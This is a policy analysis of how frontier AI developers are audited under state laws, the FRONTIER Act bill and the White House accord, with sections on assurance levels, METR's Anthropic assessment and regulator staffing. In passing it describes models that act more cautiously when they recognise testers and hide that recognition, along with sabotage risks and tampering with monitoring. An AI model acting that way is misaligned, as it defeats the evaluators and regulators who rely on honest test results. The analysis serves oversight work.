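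The rules on independence are also weak. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. If "financial interest" means only ownership or investment, an auditor could still earn more from consulting for a developer than from auditing it, as Arthur Andersen did with Enron before Enron collapsed. A court or the state could read the term more broadly.

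Illinois requires audits of AI developers but doesn't accredit the auditors. California will accredit auditors, although audits there are voluntary. The same few companies operate in both states, so a developer could hire a California IVO for its Illinois audit and cite the designation as proof of competence. But California may not publish its criteria until the day the Illinois requirement begins, so the first auditors in Illinois will probably start without any designation.

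The auditor must have access to everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer has published. The developer may protect its secrets by making the auditor work on its premises and forbidding copying or note-taking. These restrictions are understandable when a leak could help a rival or a terrorist, but they would make back-checks difficult, because an auditor without copies or notes can't later show how it reached its conclusions. A regulator that doubted an audit would have to ask the developer for the evidence.

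The developer receives the full report. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Publication lets journalists, customers and investors act on the findings. It is less useful if the developer blacks out the worst passages, and the emergency management agency may struggle to judge whether the redactions are justified, since its main work is emergencies.

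If the report reveals a violation, only the Attorney General can sue. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the deterrence formula, a first violation that saves the company more than $1 million is profitable even if it is certain to be detected. One million dollars is 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that needs an audit, and a far smaller share for the largest. The embarrassment of a bad published report may therefore deter developers more than the fine does.

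This kind of audit also gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks. If a company promises to test every model for six weeks before release, an auditor can easily find that it tested one for only four, but almost anything would satisfy a promise of "appropriate" testing.

### New York's accreditation bill

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires safety frameworks from large developers but doesn't require audits. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill that Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced on 15 May, would require them. It went to the Senate's technology committee.

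Under the bill, a "third party verifier" would report each year on whether the developer had followed its framework and where the framework is too vague for anyone to judge compliance. The verifier would also examine whether the developer's redactions were lawful and whether its public statements about catastrophic risk matched the findings. This could expose a company that publicly calls its model safe despite contrary results from its own tests.

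New York would accredit the verifiers, but only after audits had begun. Until the end of 2028, a developer could hire any verifier as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. The state office in charge would have until 1 July 2028 to write accreditation rules covering technical expertise and conflicts of interest. From 1 January 2029, developers could use only accredited verifiers. The office could also forbid a verifier's staff from going to work for a frontier developer for some time afterwards.

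This order helps a small regulator because the office could read some of the first reports before deciding what makes a verifier competent. The danger is that the firms developers chose in those first years would have the most experience and so be the easiest to accredit, even if developers had chosen them for their leniency.

The verifier would publish a summary of the report, which would make it harder for the developer to soften the findings. The developer would keep the full report for at least five years and show it to the state on request. Penalties would be the same as in Illinois, so the state would get better evidence but still depend on small fines.

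### The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of audit

Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), as introduced in July 2026, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and two kinds of private check.

The bill would require large frontier developers to have a yearly compliance audit very similar to the one in Illinois. It defines them as companies that, over the past three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Their auditors would not need a licence and would check whether a developer had followed its own framework.

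Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an IVO with a federal licence. The IVO would judge whether the framework was good enough and how the developer manages risk in practice. This is much harder than checking that a company ran the tests it promised, which an auditor can do with a checklist, because only an expert can say whether those tests would have found the danger.

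Both requirements apply only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. As developers learn to train capable models with less computing power, more of the dangerous ones could fall below the threshold, and Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

#### Licensing against an outcome

The IVO part of the bill is the closest American legislators have come to a compulsory regulatory market. Congress would set an outcome, the Commerce Department would license private bodies to verify it, and each body would propose its own tests. The outcome is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill uses the same threshold for catastrophic risk as SB 53, California's existing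 law on frontier developers.

Nobody can measure this outcome the way they can measure a car accident rate. Two honest IVOs could agree that a model has a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster and still disagree about whether its medical uses justify the risk. An IVO would therefore set part of the standard whenever it judged a model, and a developer could look for an IVO that valued the benefits highly.

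The Under Secretary would have to find every element of an applicant's plan adequate before granting a licence, and panels of experts would advise on particular dangers. Applicants would also have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding sources. This is a demanding accreditation process for a new office. The bill lets the office charge developers for the cost of registering them but provides no fee for licensing IVOs, so Congress would have to fund that work separately. Congress gave the existing AI centre in the same department at most $10 million for fiscal 2026.

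If Congress passed the bill on 1 July 2027, the Under Secretary would have until late December to write the licensing rules, and the yearly compliance audits would start by July 2028. If the first IVO with room for a customer received its licence on 1 July 2028, the very large developers would have to hire an IVO by July 2029. Because one licence would be enough to set this deadline, several developers could end up competing for a single IVO, which could then set its own price.

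#### From the report to the regulator

An IVO would report at least every six months, and more often if it thought the risks justified it. The U.S. House text gives each step a deadline:

1. The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO how it will carry out the recommended corrections.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those plans are adequate.
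4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a response that includes the opinion. It must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

Sending the report to the developer and the regulator at the same time is a simple and valuable rule. A developer that got it first could dispute it for months, or press the IVO to change it before the regulator found out. Even with this rule, a developer could try to influence a draft. The Under Secretary could obtain the unredacted report and supporting material on request, and would settle disputes over the developer's redactions.

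The IVO would have better access than an Illinois auditor. Developers could impose only security rules that were "narrowly tailored" to protect their secrets, and the IVO would have to describe in its report any serious limits on what it saw. The developer and the IVO would both keep the supporting material for at least five years so that a later inspector could retrace the work.

Assessments would also cover models that a developer uses only internally. If an IVO concluded from new information, such as a new capability in a model, that its last favourable report was wrong, it would have to send a supplemental report within seven days. If it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary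 judgement, and afterwards for renewable periods of up to 90 days.

Developers that refused to hire an IVO, denied it access or made false statements in their responses would face fines of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a new violation. A developer that hid records for 180 days could owe $180 million. Illinois caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million.

The bill leaves a gap between these two sanctions. The fines punish a developer for obstructing the assessment or breaking its own framework, and an emergency order can stop a model when disaster is near. But if an IVO finds a framework seriously inadequate, the danger is not imminent, and the developer replies on time that it disagrees, the bill itself sets no penalty for ignoring the recommendation. The Under Secretary's regulations could fill the gap, since the bill requires the office to specify when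 corrective action is mandatory. Without such rules, the regulator would lack the middle steps of an enforcement pyramid, and a developer could keep receiving critical reports without fixing its framework.

### Who answers for a danger the IVO missed

The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if the models it had verified failed to meet the standard. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer had not carried out. This resembles the payment rule that worked in Bova and colleagues' simulation, where checkers lost money only when the government found that they had missed something.

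The exception rewards an IVO for warning early, but may also encourage it to warn about everything. An IVO that recommends 200 corrections is well protected, but an official with limited time can't tell which five matter. The Under Secretary could counter this by requiring IVOs to rank the problems they find.

Revocation is a strong threat only if the IVO would lose much more from it than from annoying a customer. Suppose an IVO has three equally valuable customers. It might lose one of them over a harsh report, but it would lose all three with its licence. In the formula for an honest checker, L is three times V, so the Under Secretary would have to expose more than a third of false reports. The bill would let the office do this by ordering an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings. But the bill sets no minimum number of these back-checks, so IVOs could not know how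 often to expect one. If there were only two or three IVOs, the Under Secretary might hesitate to revoke a licence, as the American audit regulator would hesitate to ban one of the Big Four.

Lawsuits would add almost nothing to L. An IVO that was licensed when it assessed a model would be immune from nearly every claim over a catastrophe involving that model. The only exception would be for death or serious injury that the IVO caused through willful misconduct, so people who lost only property could not sue it. Victims would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, and an IVO that had followed the act and its regulations could not be guilty of willful misconduct.

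French courts made TÜV Rheinland pay PIP's victims because its auditors had negligently ignored a warning sign. An IVO that made a similar mistake before an AI catastrophe would owe the victims nothing.

There is a good argument for some protection from liability. An AI catastrophe could cost billions of dollars, far more than a testing company with a hundred employees could pay or insure against. Without immunity, the most careful firms might refuse the work and leave it to firms with little to lose. Immunity would also weaken a small company's incentives less than one might expect, because bankruptcy already limits how much it can lose in a lawsuit. The effect would be greater for a large accounting firm that entered the market, since it could pay substantial damages and would want to avoid them. Congress could keep more of the deterrent by capping an IVO's liability instead of removing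 it.

Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would give legal protection to the checker, whereas the first draft of SB 813 gave it to the developer. The difference matters because the developer decides how to build and release the model and usually has much more money than the checker. Under Obernolte's bill, victims could still sue the developer under ordinary law, so the developer would still have an incentive to prevent harm after a favourable assessment.

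### The dispute over state laws

House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). One of them would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits from developers of advanced AI, a description that fits the FRONTIER Act.

A main disagreement is whether a federal law should replace the state laws. The usual argument for replacing them is that companies can't follow fifty sets of rules. Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois law as part of an emerging patchwork. But MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds that the laws in California, New York and Illinois have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement mechanisms. OpenAI has endorsed this model as the basis for a national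 standard that grows out of state laws, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

State audit requirements are beginning to diverge. If New York passed its bill, a developer might have to satisfy both an Illinois auditor and a New York verifier each year, under different instructions. State laws already address some of this overlap. California's IVO law directs the agency to accept audits done for similar requirements where practicable. Illinois will let a developer comply with a federal law or guidance instead if the state agency finds the federal standards substantially equivalent. Illinois could therefore accept a strong federal system without Congress forcing it to.

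The FRONTIER Act would instead override state rules on audits of developers. It would ban states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations", and it's unclear whether "new" would spare existing laws. The ban on enforcement suggests that Illinois would lose its audits, but a court would probably have to decide. States could still protect children, set conditions for the AI they buy, and pass general laws that don't single out AI developers.

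The timing could leave developers without any required audit for a while. The ban on state rules would take effect as soon as the act became law, but the first federal compliance audits could come up to a year later. If Congress passed the act in the middle of 2028, Illinois might have to stop its audits in their first year, before the federal ones began.

States would keep a role in enforcement. A state attorney general who opted in would receive the IVOs' reports and could sue developers for the same fines as the federal government. This would help a small federal office, because up to fifty states could supply lawyers it doesn't have to pay. It would also make capture harder, since a federal official who ignored an unfavorable report could not stop a state from acting on it. But if the federal Attorney General sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait, so a half-hearted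 federal case could delay the state's.

### The White House accord

While Congress was debating, the companies made their own promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

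- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it hacks into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them.

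This closely resembles the checking of American companies' accounts, which involves internal controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee. But it has no outside body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to vet the auditors and recheck their work.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that writing the measures into law might eventually make sense.

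The original document had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Each will form its internal team and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each will also announce by then how it plans to introduce the technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date.

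Oddly, the auditors will arrive a month before the standards they are supposed to check companies against. The accord also sets no date for them to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could meet its deadline by signing a contract on 31 December and receive no report for years. Nor does the accord require it to publish the report or send it to the government. The Federal Trade Commission, which has sued companies over broken privacy promises, might bring a deception case against a company that falsely told customers it had passed an audit. A company that quietly ignored an auditor's advice would probably be safe.

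Still, the accord could help the legal schemes that come later. It gives AI auditors paying customers a year before Illinois requires audits, so audit firms can hire staff and learn how to examine a developer. A developer that wants to hear about its problems in private may also give its auditor better access than a law would secure. But developers are choosing the first auditors without government vetting, and those auditors will have a head start when regulators begin licensing.

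The developer pays under all the plans in the table, and all except the accord either limit how it pays or require the regulator to write rules on conflicts of interest.

| Plan | Who needs an audit | Who vets the checker | Who sees the report | What follows a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, law | Nobody | A state agency, if the checker applies | The customer | Nothing automatic, though a court may consider the audit |
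| Illinois SB 315, law with audits from 2028 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500m | Nobody | The developer; the state and the public get a redacted copy | Fines of up to $1m, then $3m, for violations |
| New York accreditation bill | Frontier developers with revenue above $500m | A state office, from 2029 | The developer; the state on request; the public gets a summary | Fines of up to $1m, then $3m, for violations |
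| FRONTIER Act bill, compliance audit | Large frontier developers | Nobody | The developer; governments and the public get a redacted copy | Fines of up to $1m a day for breaking its framework |
| FRONTIER Act bill, IVO assessment | Very large frontier developers | The Commerce Department | The regulator and the developer at once; the public gets a redacted copy | A written response, and an emergency order if the danger is imminent |
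| White House accord, pledge | The six signatories | Nobody | The company's board committee | No legal penalty |

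## What an outside auditor of frontier AI can check

Legislators and AI companies use the word "audit" for three jobs: checking that a developer follows its own safety framework, testing whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and judging whether the framework is good enough. A developer could follow its framework fully and still release a dangerous model because the framework required too little. What a regulator can learn from an audit therefore depends on which job the auditor did and how much access the auditor had.

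### Three kinds of audit

To check compliance, an auditor mostly needs documents and interviews. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks, and to have an executive read the results before approving the release. The auditor asks for the test records and the release decision, then interviews the people involved to find out whether the executive read the results or just signed the form. The auditor may rerun a few tests but otherwise hardly needs the model. Auditors in other industries do similar work, so the methods are fairly mature. But an auditor can only check promises that are specific enough, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed proposal for auditing AI developers, notes that companies' claims about their safeguards are often too vague to verify.

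Capability testing requires access to the model itself. To find out whether a model could help an amateur hacker, specialists work out which steps of a real attack are difficult and write tasks that cover them. They run the model on these tasks with the tools a hacker would have, then judge how much the model would help. The public version may refuse the tasks, so testers also need a version without safeguards, which shows what a criminal could get from the model if the safeguards failed. They learn more if they can read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, or train it further on the tasks.

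Some of these methods are more mature than others. Testers can automate benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and repeat them cheaply. Red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave in any way they can think of, depends heavily on their skill. With either method, the model may behave worse than testers observe. If they find nothing, the model may be harmless, or they may not have tried the right thing.

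To judge whether a framework is good enough, an auditor needs all of this evidence, plus the developer's unredacted safety argument, a threat model explaining who might cause harm and how, and experts in each danger, such as biologists for pathogens. This is the least mature of the auditor's jobs. Brundage and colleagues say the field has no generally accepted criteria for it, and that few outsiders have studied whether a developer's safeguards are sufficient against a specific threat. Even so, the FRONTIER Act would give this job to IVOs, and a Massachusetts bill would require independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months (Irwin 2026, *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*).

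### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors, led by Miles Brundage of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits. Some work for organisations that assess models, including the nonprofit METR and Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception. These organisations could gain from more demand for audits, but their staff know from experience what evaluators can't see.

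The paper covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft or sabotage of models and data, and harms that emerge from how people use AI, such as emotional dependence. The frontier laws in California and New York don't cover the last kind. For each risk, an auditor would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

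Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can give a false impression of the rest of the company. A developer may have a well-protected public chatbot and a more dangerous model that only its staff use. A model that is safe in a chat window may become dangerous when the company connects it to other software. Excellent protection against misuse by customers does little good if a thief can copy the model's weights and run it without safeguards. Auditors would therefore look at the models, the computing hardware and what the company uses it for, and how managers make safety decisions.

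The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Its cost figures are loose estimates, and its dates are from January 2026.

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an interface; some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Now |
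| AAL-2 | Months | Partial view inside models; samples of logs; internal safety documents; interviews across the company | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | During 2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to models, training data and safety decisions | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

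Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Neither level would reliably catch a company like PIP, whose employees hid the unapproved gel from TÜV's auditors. Even at AAL-2, the auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it. The feasible audits can find carelessness and exaggeration, but a regulator that suspects fraud needs another source of information, such as a whistleblower.

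Deep access also creates security problems. The paper suggests that auditors view the most sensitive material on company premises or company laptops, and run their tests in an environment the developer can't monitor. The developer should promise not to train its models on the test questions, since a model trained on them could pass without being safe. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do.

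Brundage and colleagues favour audits that are "predominantly private in execution but publicly overseen". They argue that governments struggle to hire specialists and that private auditors prevent the state from holding all the power over AI. But they think private auditing would become a formality without public supervision, so they want governments to set minimum standards for auditors' independence and competence, and to punish negligent or misleading audits. They propose a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, the American audit regulator. It could pay more than the civil service, have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and revoke an auditor's accreditation. Several governments could appoint members of its board. It would still have to recruit from the same small pool of experts as the auditors it supervised.

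### When governments inspect for themselves

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes from other industries, eight American and one European, including those for aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. For each, they asked who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

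Public bodies tended to do more of the work themselves when the audit involved sensitive information, verifying compliance was costly, the risks were uncertain, and a failure could badly hurt third parties. They also did more in industries with a few large firms. In aviation, public bodies take part in all three steps. For radio devices, which are numerous and rarely dangerous, private auditors collect and judge the evidence while the government checks the auditors.

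Stein and colleagues measured these conditions with rough proxies. For example, they used secrecy classifications to measure how sensitive the information is, and the length of technical standards and the share still in development to measure uncertainty. They then rated each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on these and other factors, including public attention and how specialised the auditors' skills are. They also estimated how many staff the public bodies use for auditing and scaled the numbers to an industry with $25 billion in revenue, the size of American generative AI in 2024.

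| Industry | Average rating | Public audit staff | Staff scaled to a $25bn industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 2.66 | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 2.43 | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 2.29 | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | 1.86 | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Advanced AI | 1.7–2.86 | | |

Advanced AI could rank anywhere from below power grids to above nuclear plants. Most of the uncertainty is about how dangerous the technology is, so people who disagree about that will also disagree about who should audit it. Stein and colleagues conclude that if the risks are high, a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU needs hundreds of public auditors. They expect a deep test for a single threat to take up to a dozen people. Three teams of that size would occupy nearly all of the AI Office's safety unit,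 which has about 40 people.

The study describes what governments do rather than what works, and its nine cases can't show which condition matters most. The aviation case also seems less public on closer inspection, since Boeing did most of the certification work on the 737 MAX. The staffing estimate assumes that audit work grows with an industry's revenue. The authors admit this may be wrong, and an AI company's revenue can double without the company releasing more models.

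Stein and colleagues agree with Brundage and colleagues that private firms can audit governance and security under public supervision, and can run benchmarks. They disagree about the most sensitive model tests, especially those that require access to the model's internals. Stein and colleagues would give these to public bodies or to experts those bodies appoint. Hiring such experts would be hard but possible, as Britain's AI Security Institute has shown.

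### What outside evaluators have seen

Until the end of 2025, most outside evaluators saw little more than an ordinary customer does. According to Brundage and colleagues, they rarely had more than a few weeks and often only days. Some faced strict limits on how many questions they could send, or found that the developer had updated the model mid-test. Companies often wouldn't rule out training on the evaluators' questions.

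The British and American government institutes got somewhat better access to OpenAI and Anthropic models before release, and found safety problems that the companies then fixed. METR and Apollo Research also ran pilots with deeper access. But across these projects, the extra access that Brundage and colleagues knew of consisted of some chains of thought, versions of models without safeguards, a few internal documents, one staff interview and the companies' private assurances. The evaluators could test how a model behaved, but had to trust the company's account of how it had trained the model. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a developer's safety culture.

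One of the first assessments the paper counts as an AAL-1 audit was METR's review of an Anthropic report on whether its models might sabotage their users or makers. METR read the unredacted report, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

In 2026 Anthropic let METR see much more. METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time employees worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters because rapid progress leaves less time for safety work. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would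 not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

Even with this access, METR couldn't settle how much progress had accelerated or how much of the acceleration AI had caused. Its main estimate, based on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark score, was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but this fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. The earlier figures may have understated Anthropic's models, or the company may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration but called this very uncertain.

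METR also checked a public claim against private evidence, which no outsider could have done from the public report. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the report was just below two, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

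METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR could publish this disagreement, but it has no power to make Anthropic act on it.

Readers of METR's reports have to take much of this on trust. Under the agreement, Anthropic can't block publication but can remove information in preset categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture (Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026). METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. The evaluators listed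 what they couldn't discuss and could state their main conclusions freely. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help competitors, which may well be true, but only someone with the same access could check METR's reasoning.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk teams. The company compares this to the regulators who work inside large banks, but those regulators work for the state, and the bank can't remove them. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because Anthropic can revoke the access whenever it likes. The article also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

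In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls embedding auditors in AI companies a recipe for "cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician quoted in the same article who has audited about 30 AI companies, also worries that embedded auditors will befriend the staff. But he thinks auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are useless without someone to explain them. An auditor who keeps a distance from the staff may therefore learn too little. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence that access doesn't always make evaluators timid, although it came from a project that had lasted less than three months.

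### A few hundred people, a handful of customers

Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised evaluators and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. If METR placed six people at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord, it would need 36 people, which is at least 70 percent of its staff and possibly more people than it has. All eight founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which develops shared standards, are in the United States or Britain, which is awkward for the EU's regulators.

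A headcount understates the shortage, because an audit needs many different skills. Chiodo argues that every role on a developer's team needs a counterpart on the audit team. Accounting firms could supply people who know how to check records, and universities have researchers who could learn to audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest training programmes for academics and teams that combine large firms with small specialists. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the company's work with a similar mix, including SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

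Charities and the AI companies themselves provide most of the money for these evaluators. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the eleven-week assessment, but it used free tokens, the units of text by which companies measure and bill the use of their models. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that OpenAI paid for the $400,000 worth of tokens METR used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Charitable funding also raises suspicions. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that takes a strong interest in AI risk.

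Independence is harder for auditors of frontier AI than for financial auditors because there are so few developers to audit. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 percent of their fees. An AI auditor that worked only for the six signatories and earned the same from each would get nearly 17 percent of its fees from each one. It would need at least seven equal clients to stay below 15 percent. It could also take on other work, which would reduce its dependence on any one developer but leave less time for frontier audits.

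Aviation also has few large manufacturers, but the FAA's right to inspect Boeing doesn't depend on Boeing's goodwill. Even an unpaid AI evaluator working under a voluntary contract could lose access to the next model after a harsh report. Aviation and accounting also have detailed standards that make a lenient inspection easier to recognise. Many of the people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that make them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit but let other team members take part if they disclose their holdings. They would also let recent employees do narrow technical work under supervision.

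### Models that change after the audit

An auditor examines a particular version of a system, and the developer may change it the next day. Even without retraining the model, the developer can loosen a filter, give the model a new tool, rewrite its standing instructions, or send some questions to a cheaper model. Any of these changes can make a dangerous request more likely to succeed, so an annual certificate may describe a system that is no longer in use.

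Brundage and colleagues propose checking things more often the faster they change. Auditors would examine management and safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs, releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor the public interface continuously with software. Each audit report would state the conditions on which its conclusions depend, such as the model version and safety settings, and the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level if any of those conditions changed. One tool already checks whether the model behind an interface has changed by comparing its "fingerprint" over time. But nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger a new audit, and a new audit for every small update would leave auditors no time for other work.

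Software can do some of the auditors' work, such as running thousands of benchmark questions overnight, searching logs for unusual activity and alerting a person when a model's behaviour shifts. METR used most of its free tokens at Anthropic for data analysis, which may help explain how so few people got through so much material. But an auditor who uses the developer's own model to analyse evidence about that developer depends partly on the system under examination. Computing can also be expensive. METR's $400,000 token bill for one investigation was within the price range Brundage and colleagues estimated for an entire AAL-1 audit.

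Automated tests also work less well when a model can tell who is testing it. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while changing the apparent identity of the user. The effects were small on average, but the models gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work for AI companies. Some older models' chains of thought showed that they had recognised the person. Newer models' chains of thought no longer show this, so the problem is harder for an auditor to notice. Chiodo wants to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't expect a test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that sampling ordinary conversations can't anticipate new problems.

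Automation saves the most labour on tests that experts have already designed. People still have to imagine new dangers, interview staff and decide whether a safety argument is convincing, and these tasks need the scarcest skills. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to make audits cheaper, but warn that auditors may spend the savings on more computing power as models become more dangerous.

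## Which combination fits a small AI regulator

Imagine a regulator with 40 technical staff, about as many as the EU AI Office's safety unit, that has to supervise ten large frontier developers. It could organise the work in four ways:

- **Developer-chosen audits.** Each developer hires an auditor every year, as Illinois will require, and nobody repeats the auditor's work.
- **Assigned audits.** The regulator licenses auditors, assigns them to developers by lottery, pays them from a levy on the industry and back-checks a fifth of their work.
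- **Assigned audits with rewards.** The regulator also pays insiders who report violations.
- **Direct inspection.** The regulator's own staff inspect every developer, and industry fees pay for a larger workforce, much as fees pay for drug approval in the United States.

### How much staff time each package takes

The estimates depend on these assumptions, most of them invented:

- Half of the 40 staff are busy whatever happens with audits. Five set standards, eight handle incidents and emergencies, and seven investigate violations and support court cases.
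- A full yearly check of a developer has five parts. Four test its models for one danger each, such as help with biological weapons, and the fifth checks whether the developer followed its own framework.
- A danger test takes 12 people two months, or two person-years. The team size is the upper estimate of Stein and colleagues. The framework check takes one person-year, so a full check takes nine per developer and 90 for all ten.
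- Reading an audit report and following it up takes a quarter of a person-year.
- Five auditors hold licences, and supervising each takes half a person-year.
- The regulator repeats ten of the 50 audit parts each year. A repeat takes half as long as the original, because the auditor has already designed the tests and kept the records.
- Insiders send 100 tips a year. Each takes a week to screen, and six lead to investigations of four person-months.

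| Person-years needed each year | Developer-chosen audits | Assigned audits | Assigned audits with rewards | Direct inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards, incidents and cases | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Reading audit reports | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Supervising auditors | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Back-checks | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Tips | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Inspecting developers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| **Regulator's total** | **22.5** | **34** | **38** | **110** |
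| Private auditors' work | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

A regulator with 40 staff has enough people to run any of the three packages that use private auditors. Direct inspection would take 70 more people, and without them the regulator could inspect only two developers a year.

Delegation doesn't save expert labour overall. Assigned audits with rewards take 128 person-years, counting the private auditors, compared with 110 for direct inspection, because back-checks duplicate work and the auditors need supervision. If every expert cost $400,000 a year, the bill would be about $51 million instead of $44 million. The case for delegation is that audit firms can hire people a government can't. Even so, 90 auditors would be a large share of the few hundred people who now evaluate frontier AI full-time.

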